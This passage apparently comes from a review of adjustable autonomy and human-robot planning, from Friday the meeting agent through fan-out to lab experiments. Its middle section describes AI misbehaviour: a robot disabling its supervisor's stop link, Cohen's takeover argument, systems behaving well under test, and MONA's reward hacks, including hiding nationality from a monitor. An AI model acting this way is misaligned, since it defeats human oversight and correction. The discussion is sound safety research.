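The third failure is the absurd series of delays from the delivery example. The second and fourth show the problem with a fixed time limit. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstations, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If reply times vary as the model assumes, a five-minute limit would run out before the user replied to 37 per cent of the questions sent to a workstation and 92 per cent of those sent to a handheld. When users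 were away from their desks, Friday would therefore usually wait five minutes and then make the decision itself.

The second version used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards and penalties. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation, taking later consequences into account. Friday's model had 2,800 situations for each meeting. It penalized every delay and gave a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite penalty.

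Ten people used this system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. None of the four earlier failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one research group whose members included the designers. It doesn't show that the full model was necessary, since a five-minute limit and a ban on cancelling meetings might also have prevented the worst errors. The researchers had also used the model to decide when to stop taking bids from people willing to present at the weekly meeting, but they found that three lines of code closed the bidding at nearly the same times. Users also adapted to the software.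 Some arrived a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), the team's retrospective, lists privacy and social norms among the project's lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

The expected utilities that the researchers calculated for Friday need similar care. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking before acting scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting alone and asking first both scored 14.6, and waiting indefinitely scored about minus 200 quadrillion. That last figure greatly overstates the harm of a late meeting because the researchers assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, partly to simplify the mathematics.

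Some users wanted to overrule the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid certain actions outright. A user could, for instance, stop Friday from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting. A ban applied however much utility was lost. These bans are the only part of the model that deals with the authority to decide. The rest concerns ability, and gives the decision to whoever is likely to produce the best result, after accounting for the harm caused by waiting. Without the bans, the software also determines who makes each decision.

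### Asking before help is needed

A person needs more preparation to take over a moving robot than to answer a question about a meeting, because they first have to work out what is going on. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) builds this preparation time into a Markov decision process. The model combines two controllers, a robot and a human supervisor, each with its own actions. Each situation consists of the state of the world and the supervisor's level of attention, from 0 to *n*. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the supervisor can take control only at the top level.

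The robot therefore has to ask for attention several steps before it reaches the difficult part. At each step the model chooses an action for whoever is in control, and a request for more, less or the same amount of attention from the supervisor. It subtracts penalties for the action and for the supervisor's attention from the reward. The model also includes a probability that the supervisor will refuse or be too busy.

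Because a supervisor can refuse requests for attention, a robot may need to start asking well before it needs help. Suppose attention has to rise three levels and each request succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the robot starts asking three steps before a patch of rubble, all three requests have to succeed, so the supervisor will be ready in time only 34 per cent of the time. If it starts six steps before, the figure rises to 93 per cent, but the supervisor will often spend time watching a robot that doesn't need help yet. The model has to include that time when comparing the options.

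Mouaddib and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that must photograph three places on a seven-by-seven grid, parts of which are too cluttered for it to cross safely alone. They also ran the method on a real robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones. They don't report how often it asked or how well it performed, so the trial shows little more than that the method can run on a robot.

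A machine's behavior while it waits for help matters as much as when it asks. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) distinguishes machines by whether their planning includes human help. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck in a corner has no plan that involves its owner. A machine whose plans include people can still reach a dead end, a state from which it can't achieve its goal even with help. A Mars rover is in a dead end if its battery is flat and it can no longer recharge. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" if its plans include human help and it always stays in a safe state until that help comes, even when people are slow or make mistakes. He suggests that software should plan first to avoid dead ends and only then to reach the goal efficiently.

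The guarantee depends on assumptions about people. Zilberstein assumes that a person will eventually act. A machine that is strong if someone answers within an hour may not be strong if nobody answers for a day.

### When the person may be wrong

The Electric Elves software treated any answer from a user as correct. That is reasonable when it asks whether the user plans to attend a meeting, but not when the person is directing fire engines. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe report in *RIAACT* that in earlier disaster simulations, human advice sometimes made the team of software agents perform worse. The person had a better view of the whole city, but each agent had more information about its own surroundings.

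RIAACT, published in 2008, adds disagreement to the model. The person or the machine may object to a decision the other makes. The team can carry out the decision anyway or try to resolve the disagreement, which should lead to a better decision but takes an uncertain amount of time. The model treats time as continuous, so the solution is a set of thresholds measured in seconds before the deadline.

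In one test, Schurr and colleagues assumed that a person takes about three seconds to decide and that resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, though often much more or less. If the agents held the decision, they did best to pass it to the person as long as more than 3.9 seconds remained before the deadline. A person who held it should try to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remained, and otherwise hand it back. If the agents had decided and the person disagreed, trying to resolve the disagreement was worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. For about eleven seconds, then, the person still has time to make a new decision but not to resolve a disagreement about one the agents have already made.

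The researchers then simulated six fire engines and a human commander whose decision the agents disputed. The deadline was 8.7 seconds away, and the agents' objection was right half the time. Over 50 runs at each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but was still statistically significant when resolving them took 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2. At that setting, only about one attempt in twenty would finish before the deadline.

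The commander was simulated too, and a real one might take offence at the objection, or give in to it too easily.

### Today's question and tomorrow's attention

These models mostly take a person's willingness to answer as given, but an operator who has answered forty trivial questions may look at the forty-first less carefully. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) propose accounting for this in the plan. Besides the state of the task, their model tracks the state of the interaction, meaning who has the initiative and how responsive the other side is likely to be. When a person's engagement is declining, the best plan may be to delay, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, depending partly on how each choice affects the person's later attention.

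In the delivery example, being able to ask is worth 1.25 points per decision while the dispatcher replies in five minutes on average. If needless questions push the average reply to twenty minutes, the best the robot can do is wait one minute and then act, which is worth only 0.1 points more than not asking. A robot that considers each question separately could easily use up the dispatcher's patience on small gains and have no help when it needs it.

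Questions could also increase a person's engagement. An operator who hears from a robot once a month may have forgotten how it works, so an occasional question might be worth asking just to keep them involved. Shekhar and colleagues allow for plans that preserve or increase engagement. But their three-page conceptual paper leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version and includes no measurement of how quickly questions wear people out. Without one, a designer can't use the model to determine whether ten questions an hour is too many.

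### One person, many robots

How much a question burdens a person also depends on what else they have to do, which often includes looking after other robots. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, compare neglect to the delay on a communication link. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B delays control of robot A, just as distance does, but voluntarily. A neglected robot fails almost at once if it depends on direct steering, but one that follows waypoints keeps working until it runs out of them.

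Neglect time puts a number on this, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it to calculate fan-out. If each robot also needs a certain interaction time whenever the person attends to it, then

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the person is attending to. With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of thirty seconds, fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 robots. If the neglect time is two minutes instead, fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 robots.

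A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, so that it takes longer to get into trouble. More independence can also lengthen interaction time. They imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, which takes the user so long to write that the gain disappears.

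Real fan-out also tends to fall short of the formula. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user, by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high. Video recordings showed that users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

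Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If each robot in the fleet adds two seconds to every interaction, the fan-out of 21 drops to 12, while the fan-out of 5 drops only to 4. Because the drop is greater for large fleets, a company can't safely estimate staffing for a hundred robots from a test with five.

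### When requests arrive together

The formula also assumes that the robots take turns. At a fan-out of 21, the operator spends thirty seconds on each robot and gets back to the first just as its ten minutes run out. If the robots' requests instead come independently and at random, and neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 95 seconds for the operator. On average, nearly three robots are waiting, even though the operator is idle 13 per cent of the time.

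Waits are much longer when requests share a cause. If all 21 robots ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes while the operator deals with the other twenty. In any fleet at the limit of its fan-out, the last robot in such a queue waits exactly one neglect time. An operator who had to start on every request within a minute could take only three robots, so the fleet would need seven operators instead of one. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their work on supervising several robots assumes independent tasks. Vehicles in one city, however, share its weather, road closures and electricity supply, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

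With time limits, this affects who decides as well as how long the robots wait. Suppose the 21 robots are delivery robots like the one at the locked door, and each acts alone after four minutes. If they all ask for help at once, an operator who needs thirty seconds per question can answer eight of them in that time. The other thirteen decide for themselves, whereas without a time limit they would stand still. A person would make most of these decisions on an ordinary day, but the robots make most of them when an event affects the whole fleet, and their designers may well not have prepared them for such an event.

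Better scheduling would help only a little. Letting the operator answer a shared question once for the whole fleet would help more. The operator could set one rule for all locked doors instead of deciding on 21 doors separately. The operator would then be deciding over a longer horizon, and a mistake would affect every robot. Scerri and colleagues, whose model treats each decision separately, recognise that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them, but they leave the problem to future work.

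### The numbers nobody has

Reply times are the easiest input to measure for these models, but even they vary by place, by task and by how many questions came before. A wrong estimate can make asking worse than never asking. In the delivery example, if the dispatcher takes twenty minutes on average to reply and the robot still waits four, it gets 5.3 points, compared with 6 if it never asks.

The quality of decisions is harder to know. If the dispatcher's choice is worth only 7 points instead of 10, the same four-minute strategy yields 5.6, again worse than acting alone. Designers can estimate a person's error rate on common problems by checking past answers, though people improve with practice and get worse when tired. The quality of the machine's own decisions is harder to estimate, because the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the choice of whether to ask matters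 most. The Friday that cancelled the director's meeting was applying its rules correctly. The problem is worse for vehicles because of rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone can dominate the expected quality of a decision, and a company would need a very long record to distinguish it from one in ten million.

Scerri and colleagues tested how far Friday's choices depended on three of the costs and values they had set. Small changes near the original settings made little difference, but small changes elsewhere sometimes altered the plan sharply. Friday asked most often when the cost of changing a meeting was intermediate. When that cost was low, it could change the meeting without asking, and when the cost was very high, it could leave the meeting where it was.

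The harm a model assigns to delay is partly measured and partly chosen. When a robotaxi waits for an answer in a narrow street, it delays the drivers behind it and perhaps an ambulance, but the company that runs the car chooses the number that represents this harm. A high enough number makes the car act alone instead of waiting for a person, and the mathematics works whichever number the company chooses.

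These methods suit decisions that come up often enough for someone to learn how quickly and how well people answer. A fleet of autonomous vehicles may need a person's help thousands of times a week to get past a parked van. A company decides far less often whether to open a service in a new city, and it may not know for years whether it chose well.

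## The argument over limiting how far ahead a machine plans

The delivery robot at the locked door has nothing to gain by keeping the dispatcher from answering, because the dispatcher chooses better than the robot does and a call for help never ends with the robot switched off. Some researchers argue that this changes once a machine is capable enough and pursues its goal over a long enough period, because people who can stop it could then keep it from reaching the goal. If so, people would have to limit how far ahead the machine plans, as well as reserve the right to make long-horizon decisions, to keep control of those decisions.

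The argument is mostly about reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The software acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions that lead to high rewards more frequent. Designers choose how many future rewards count. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". Other agents look ahead a fixed number of steps or plan to go on forever.

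### A two-step example

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each shift it works. After the first shift a supervisor inspects it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the supervisor takes it out of service for good. During the first shift the robot can disable the radio link that the supervisor uses to stop it, but doing so takes time and loses it 1 point.

| | First shift | Second shift, on average | Total |
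|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the link alone | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Disables the link | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The robot earns more reward by leaving the link alone if only the first shift counts, but by disabling it if both shifts count. This doesn't require the robot to fear being switched off, and the reward includes no term for the supervisor.

If corrections are rare, the problem still appears, but only when the machine plans further ahead. If the chance of removal is one in a thousand, disabling the link saves an average of 0.01 points for each later shift, so it raises the total score once more than 100 later shifts count.

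The designers could subtract 20 points for disabling the link, which works if they anticipate that the machine might do so and can detect it. They could also fit an emergency stop that no software can override. These measures are probably enough for a warehouse robot. A machine that can find ways around its supervisors that no designer anticipated is harder to control.

### The case for a ban

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue in the journal *Science* that developers should not be allowed to build such machines. Their term is "long-term planning agent", meaning an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author, set out the underlying premises in a 2024 interview with the podcast host Jakub Kraus:

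1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than the effort.
3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
4. Experimenting with that channel is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would take control away from people, and it can expect that course to succeed.

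An agent that meets all five conditions would probably take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum. After that, it could only do better by reducing the chance that someone ever interrupts the reward. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a reason to spend more resources on reducing it. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

Much of the argument depends on the premise about the reward channel. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post about the *Science* article, objects that reinforcement learning doesn't require a system to value reward. A reward may only make the preceding response more likely, much as practice strengthens a habit. This accurately describes a lot of training, and it weakens the inference that a system trained with rewards would seize control of them, since no training run has ever rewarded a takeover. The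 objection is weaker for tampering that the software stumbles on during training, because the reward strengthens that behaviour whether or not the software values anything. It doesn't apply to a planner that explicitly adds up future rewards, as in the warehouse table.

The case for a ban also depends on the claim that testing won't reveal the danger. According to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, testers seem to have to give a system the opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. They could simulate the opportunity, but Cohen told Kraus that a system able to recognise the test would behave well until its release, so years of good results on weaker systems would be no evidence of how it would behave. The worry is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because a clean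 test record no longer counts for much.

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting, controls on production, and restrictions on the resources needed to build these agents. The ban would apply only above some level of capability, which regulators would estimate partly from the computing power used in training. Cohen was vague about the level and accepted that the ban would cover some harmless systems. He would relax it if researchers learned to show that a particular design was safe.

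The capability threshold is essential because the definition alone covers far too much. Remote Agent, NASA's spacecraft software with goals spanning several years, arguably meets the definition, but there is no need to ban it because it could not model its operators, let alone deceive them.

Cohen has also designed a short-horizon alternative. A person and an AI work together in a sealed room, and the AI's rewards count only until the session ends. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing the AI causes outside can raise its reward. This arrangement is inconvenient, and it would be worse for a robot, whose work is outside the room. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) lists short horizons and imitation of people among the known remedies, all of which appear to make a system less capable. Cohen concludes that countries will need to coordinate,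 since any country that accepts the restriction alone falls behind.

### Would short-horizon machines fall behind?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that long-term planning machines might not outcompete people who have short-term AI to help them, which they consider the relevant comparison. They imagine one company run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They define "short-term" broadly, to include driving a car, winning a game of chess and designing a bridge, because people can judge each result on its own merits. A ten-year company strategy is long-term. Their proposal therefore gives machines most of the short and medium planning and leaves the long planning to people.

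Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the difficulty of predicting further ahead grows faster than intelligence can compensate. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage disappears over longer periods. They expect the same in business and politics, and cite Swedish army entrance tests in which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than men who went into professions such as medicine.

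Barak and Edelman also expect long-horizon training to be difficult. If software gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, then fewer than 1 per cent of hundred-step attempts produce any reward to learn from. Short-horizon training avoids this problem. They add that it also gives software no reason to sacrifice one task for the next. A program that writes code and the tests for its future code could gain by writing a bad test now and passing it easily later. But if training rewards each task separately, the later gain doesn't count towards the reward for writing the test.

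In reply, other researchers doubted the evidence about leaders. They argued that boards and voters also select for charisma and luck, which would lower the average test score of chief executives even if intelligence helped at every level. They also argued that a comparison among humans is weak evidence about a machine whose intelligence is far outside the human range.

The weather comparison also may not hold, because money and technology accumulate over decades, so a plan to acquire more of both can succeed without a detailed forecast. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of such trends, and extra intelligence adds little to them. That may be true, but it doesn't do much to answer Cohen's argument, in which the dangerous plan is as simple as getting resources and keeping people from interfering. A long-horizon machine also doesn't need a huge advantage to spread.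 One reply suggested that almost everyone would adopt it for a benefit equivalent to 50 per cent more computing power, unless rules or shared norms held them back.

The most serious replies concern what short-horizon training produces. A company that rewards a coding system for results also rewards it for hiding bad results, for example by altering logs or faking user reports, and the system needs no long-term goal to do this. If the company discovers some of the tampering months later and trains the system not to do it, the system may learn to stop, or it may learn to tamper only where nobody will find out even months later. To learn the second lesson, it must consider a longer period than the company intended.

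Long-term goals might also arise by accident. A system that acquired one during training would have a reason to score well on every short task, because doing so would keep training from changing the goal. Its scores would look the same as those of a system whose only goal was to do the tasks. One critic put the chance of a serious and stubborn problem of this kind at about 25 per cent, and the chance of significant trouble from tampering at 40 per cent, but called the second figure a wild guess.

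Edelman's side defended the original case by arguing that a company harmed by its own software has every reason to fix it, just as it would deal with a dishonest accountant. It also argued that hidden goals would have to appear very consistently to make short-horizon AI useless. Both points are fair, but the first fails if most of the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution. Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter.

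### Training one step at a time

Part of Barak and Edelman's 2022 case, that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, is now out of date. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that developers increasingly use it to train language models over many steps. The Google DeepMind team studies reward hacking, in which software earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling the link now to collect points later.

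Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises the sum of present and future rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

(Designers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA instead maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The software can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps look promising to the overseer.

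In the warehouse example, leaving the link alone earns 10 points plus approval, and disabling it earns 9 plus approval. An overseer who sees no benefit in disabling the link gives no extra approval for it, so leaving the link alone scores higher. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the sabotage, as long as they see no reason to reward it. But if disabling the link looks like useful maintenance and earns 2 extra points of approval, it again scores higher than leaving the link alone. MONA can't prevent a hack that succeeds in a single step by fooling the overseer.

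Unlike most forms of control discussed so far, this one has the overseer judge the machine's steps during training. Nobody has to react while the machine is moving, and the overseer can spend a week on one step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. The set-up closely resembles Barak and Edelman's imagined programmer, and the result supports them because separate rewards removed the incentive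 to write bad tests. It also shows how easily the incentive returns when a developer adds the rewards together.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't.

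A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to be secretive. The researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting is the most like a robot's task. An agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole. Each block is worth 1 point, and a camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can score with both. Each move loses only 0.01 points, so the extra moves needed to block the camera lose far less than the second block adds. Agents that counted only the next step plus approval pushed in one block, as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera.

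Between those extremes, a longer horizon brought more hacking but usually better performance, especially when the researchers made the approval less accurate. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. In the paper's artificial three-step problem, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. In another experiment, the researchers expected two bidding agents to collude if training counted their rewards across a whole series of auctions instead of one auction at a time. The agents tried colluding but didn't keep doing it, which the researchers blame on the training set-up.

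### What the restriction loses

MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. Rejecting it would have been a pure loss in Go, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a baffling move could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the reward.

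An overseer has to approve a step based on whether it seems good beforehand, so the method gives up some of the most useful feedback for improving the overseer's estimates, which is what actually happened. When the researchers in the loan experiment instead based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hack came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy.

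Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task with DeepMind's released code and data. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with approval from an ideal source never did. Real overseers aren't ideal, so Heath also tested approval from a model that had learned to give it. The best such version also avoided hacking, but it did the intended job only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with ideal approval. In these small pilot runs, the agent was safe largely because it seldom got anything done, though more training might help.

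Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for machines whose strategies people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

### Limiting the number of steps between checks

A regulator can't easily inspect how far ahead a machine plans, and computing power is a poor substitute measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that much of recent AI's planning ability comes from computation after training, which a limit on training misses. Several copies of a system can also share that computation, or store the results for later. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement.

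The developer would first list the permitted actions and exclude any that are dangerous on their own. The remaining danger comes from combining harmless actions. In the simplest version, a regulator allows sequences of *T* actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. The developer submits the list, the proposed limit and the evidence. When the agent reaches the limit, it shuts down or continues under close human supervision.

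A great advantage of the rule is that people can count actions without knowing the agent's goals. Its weakness is that it covers all possible sequences of actions, which are too many to test. With 20 permitted actions, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten, so testers can only sample them, and an agent that plans well won't choose its sequence at random. Osogami himself notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date. The actions of several agents may also combine by chance, and he has no solution for this.

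For a robot, the effect of a limit on actions depends on what counts as an action. The lowest level of Albus's hierarchy issues 200 motor commands a second, so a limit of 1,000 commands would stop the vehicle after five seconds, while a limit of 1,000 deliveries might last months. Osogami would let developers count only actions with a real effect outside the machine, but nearly everything a moving vehicle does has one. Some laws already limit how long or where a machine may act alone, and those limits are easier to check.

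A limit on the number of actions also does not stop an agent from planning beyond that limit. An agent allowed 100 actions can use them to prepare for the next 100 if it expects a person to approve those too. If the limit is low, frequent requests for approval may make the supervisor less attentive, as trivial questions can.

### Which premises fit present robots

Tampering with rewards is already a problem for robots. Any robot trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a badly placed sensor, and the camera experiment needed only a small grid and a standard algorithm. Most of Cohen's other premises don't fit today's robots. A robotaxi's driving software plans a path to a passenger's destination on streets the company selected. It doesn't predict what its operators will do next month, can't take over their offices, and has no apparent way to tell a test from ordinary service. Tests can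 still miss rare situations, but not because the car behaves differently during them.

That could change, starting with the top layer. In humanoid robots with a design like Helix, the premises about hypotheses and deception would first become plausible in the slower network that interprets language. A physical stop button would still stop the robot in the room, but not a copy of the model running elsewhere.

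MONA would be little use at the short horizon, even for a very capable robot. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and a car can kill someone in a second. The method is better suited to medium-horizon choices, such as the order of jobs in a shift, where an overseer can judge each choice in advance.

The closest thing to a long-horizon reward in robotics today may be a company's performance target. Operators want fewer human interventions per month because each one takes staff time. If a company trained its fleet software directly to reduce that number, it would be rewarding the software for avoiding correction. The software could then learn to ask for help too rarely, even without planning ahead.

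## Experiments on people and robots planning together

Nobody can run a controlled trial of a decision whose results take years to appear. Medium-horizon decisions are much easier to test, because researchers can give the same job to people, software and a mix of the two, and compare the results the same afternoon.

### Who hands out the work

One of the most direct tests took place in a mock factory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each worked in a team with a human assistant, played by one of the researchers, and a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. The team had to fetch, check and build eight kits of Lego parts. The people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. Only one worker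 at a time could use each of the two fetching stations, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

Every participant did the job three times, in varying order. In one round, they assigned all 16 tasks themselves. In another, they chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. In all three rounds, the robot's software decided the order of the tasks and told each team member when to start, so participants controlled only part of the plan even when they assigned every task.

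| Who assigned the work | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Giving the robot authority made the team faster, mostly because people were slow to plan. Planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds between the top and bottom rows. The participants were writing their assignments on blank paper for the first time, and Gombolay and colleagues accept that they might have become quicker with practice. The gain in assembly was about a minute. Participants gained roughly as much from experience, with average assembly time falling from 585 seconds in the first trial to 519 in the third. Varying the order of the trials kept this practice effect from distorting the comparison.

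Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the work, and least willing if they had to assign it all themselves. The researchers had expected them to like sharing the decision best. Participants answered without knowing their times. One called planning for three workers a headache, but another saw "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few suggested that the robot should assign the work but let a person override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. The experiment didn't include this kind of human veto.

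The researchers repeated the experiment with a human in the robot's place to test whether people simply dislike scheduling and would hand it to anyone. This co-leader fetched at the robot's slow pace and pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper, while the same software produced it. Participants' preference for giving up the decision was much weaker than it had been with the robot. Their ratings differed significantly between the three arrangements on only two questions, both about how well the team had performed. They also felt that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and trusted them more than the robot did.

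People also used their authority differently with a robot partner than with a human one. When participants chose only their own work, those with a robot partner took on about 12 per cent more than the software would have given them, and those with a human partner took on about 11 per cent less. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that this is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take them and overestimate how long it will take others. If so, people who keep the right to assign work may assign themselves too much.

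In a shorter 2014 paper with the same title, Gombolay and colleagues also report that participants who could choose only their own tasks tended to pick ones that didn't depend on anyone else. For 58 per cent of them, the chosen work was more self-contained than what the robot would have assigned, compared with 38 per cent when they planned for the whole team. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and the difference was barely significant. But it fits the objection from Johnson and colleagues that tasks depend on one another, because a person with authority over one part of a plan has little reason to make that part fit well with the rest.

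The experiment leaves out much that matters in a factory. Each participant worked for a single 90-minute session and did not risk losing a job to the robot. Someone who takes orders from a robot every day for years might come to resent it, or might stop noticing. The job also suited the software unusually well. The researchers had timed every worker on every task beforehand, all the rules were known, and participants knew nothing about the work that the software didn't. There were also far too many possible schedules for anyone to compare in their head.

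Experienced planners often have knowledge that algorithms lack. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carrier decks in which veteran operators used rules of thumb to quickly produce better plans than optimisation algorithms did.

### When the plan keeps moving

The kit team made one plan and carried it out, but in military planning the tasks change during the mission, so the planner has to keep extending and revising the schedule. Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, studied a command-and-control task of this type. They describe collaboration between a person and planning software as ranging from plans led by the person to plans led by the software, and tested three versions.

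None was clearly best across their measures. Cummings and Bruni conclude that designers must weigh the operator's workload, how closely the system behaves as intended, and how well the mission goes. This qualifies the Lego result, because giving the software the lead was not clearly best overall in an uncertain situation. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that uncertainty was the reason.

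### Planning a search flight

In a third experiment, a person and software together did better than either alone. Lin and Goodrich (2015), in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, asked 26 students to plan one-hour flights for a camera drone searching for a missing person. A map showed how likely the person was to be in each place. A flight scored well if it covered the likely places, and the best path any participant found counted as 100 per cent. One search was invented, and the other was based on the real case of an elderly couple reported missing near a state park in Virginia, with a second map showing where vegetation would make them hard to spot.

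Participants had five minutes to plan each flight and could start again as often as they liked. Meanwhile they had to answer simple questions in a chat window, about four a minute, as a searcher might during a real operation. They used three methods:

- **Manual.** They flew a simulated drone along the path with the arrow keys.
- **Patterns.** They joined up spirals, straight lines and back-and-forth sweeps.
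- **Sliding autonomy.** They could mark a point where the next stretch should end, and they set a slider for how many minutes it should last. The software drew a path at once, and redrew it as the slider moved. When they liked the path they approved it and went on to the next stretch.

The slider set how far ahead the software could plan each time it was given authority. At five minutes, the software could only refine the search of one small area, while at sixty minutes it planned the whole flight.

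| Method | Average score | Workload, out of 100 | Chat questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 59% | 62 | 53% |
| Patterns | 73% | 49 | 57% |
| Sliding autonomy | 95% | 49 | 55% |

Sliding autonomy gave much better flights than the other methods for no more effort. The workload figures come from a standard questionnaire, and the differences in missed questions are too small to be meaningful. The software alone scored 96 per cent on the invented search and 78 per cent on the real one. With sliding autonomy, 23 of the 26 participants beat the software on the invented search and 24 did on the real one. They made about three attempts per flight and only the best counted, which may explain part of their advantage.

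Whether a person and a program planning together do better than software alone also depends on the software. The program in the experiment had to be fast enough to redraw a path while someone dragged a slider. Lin and Goodrich compared the results with a slower program that took several good paths and kept improving them. The slower program did slightly worse than the average participant on the invented search but about five points better on the real one, where only 7 of the 26 people beat it. They conclude that better planning software might matter more than letting people take part.

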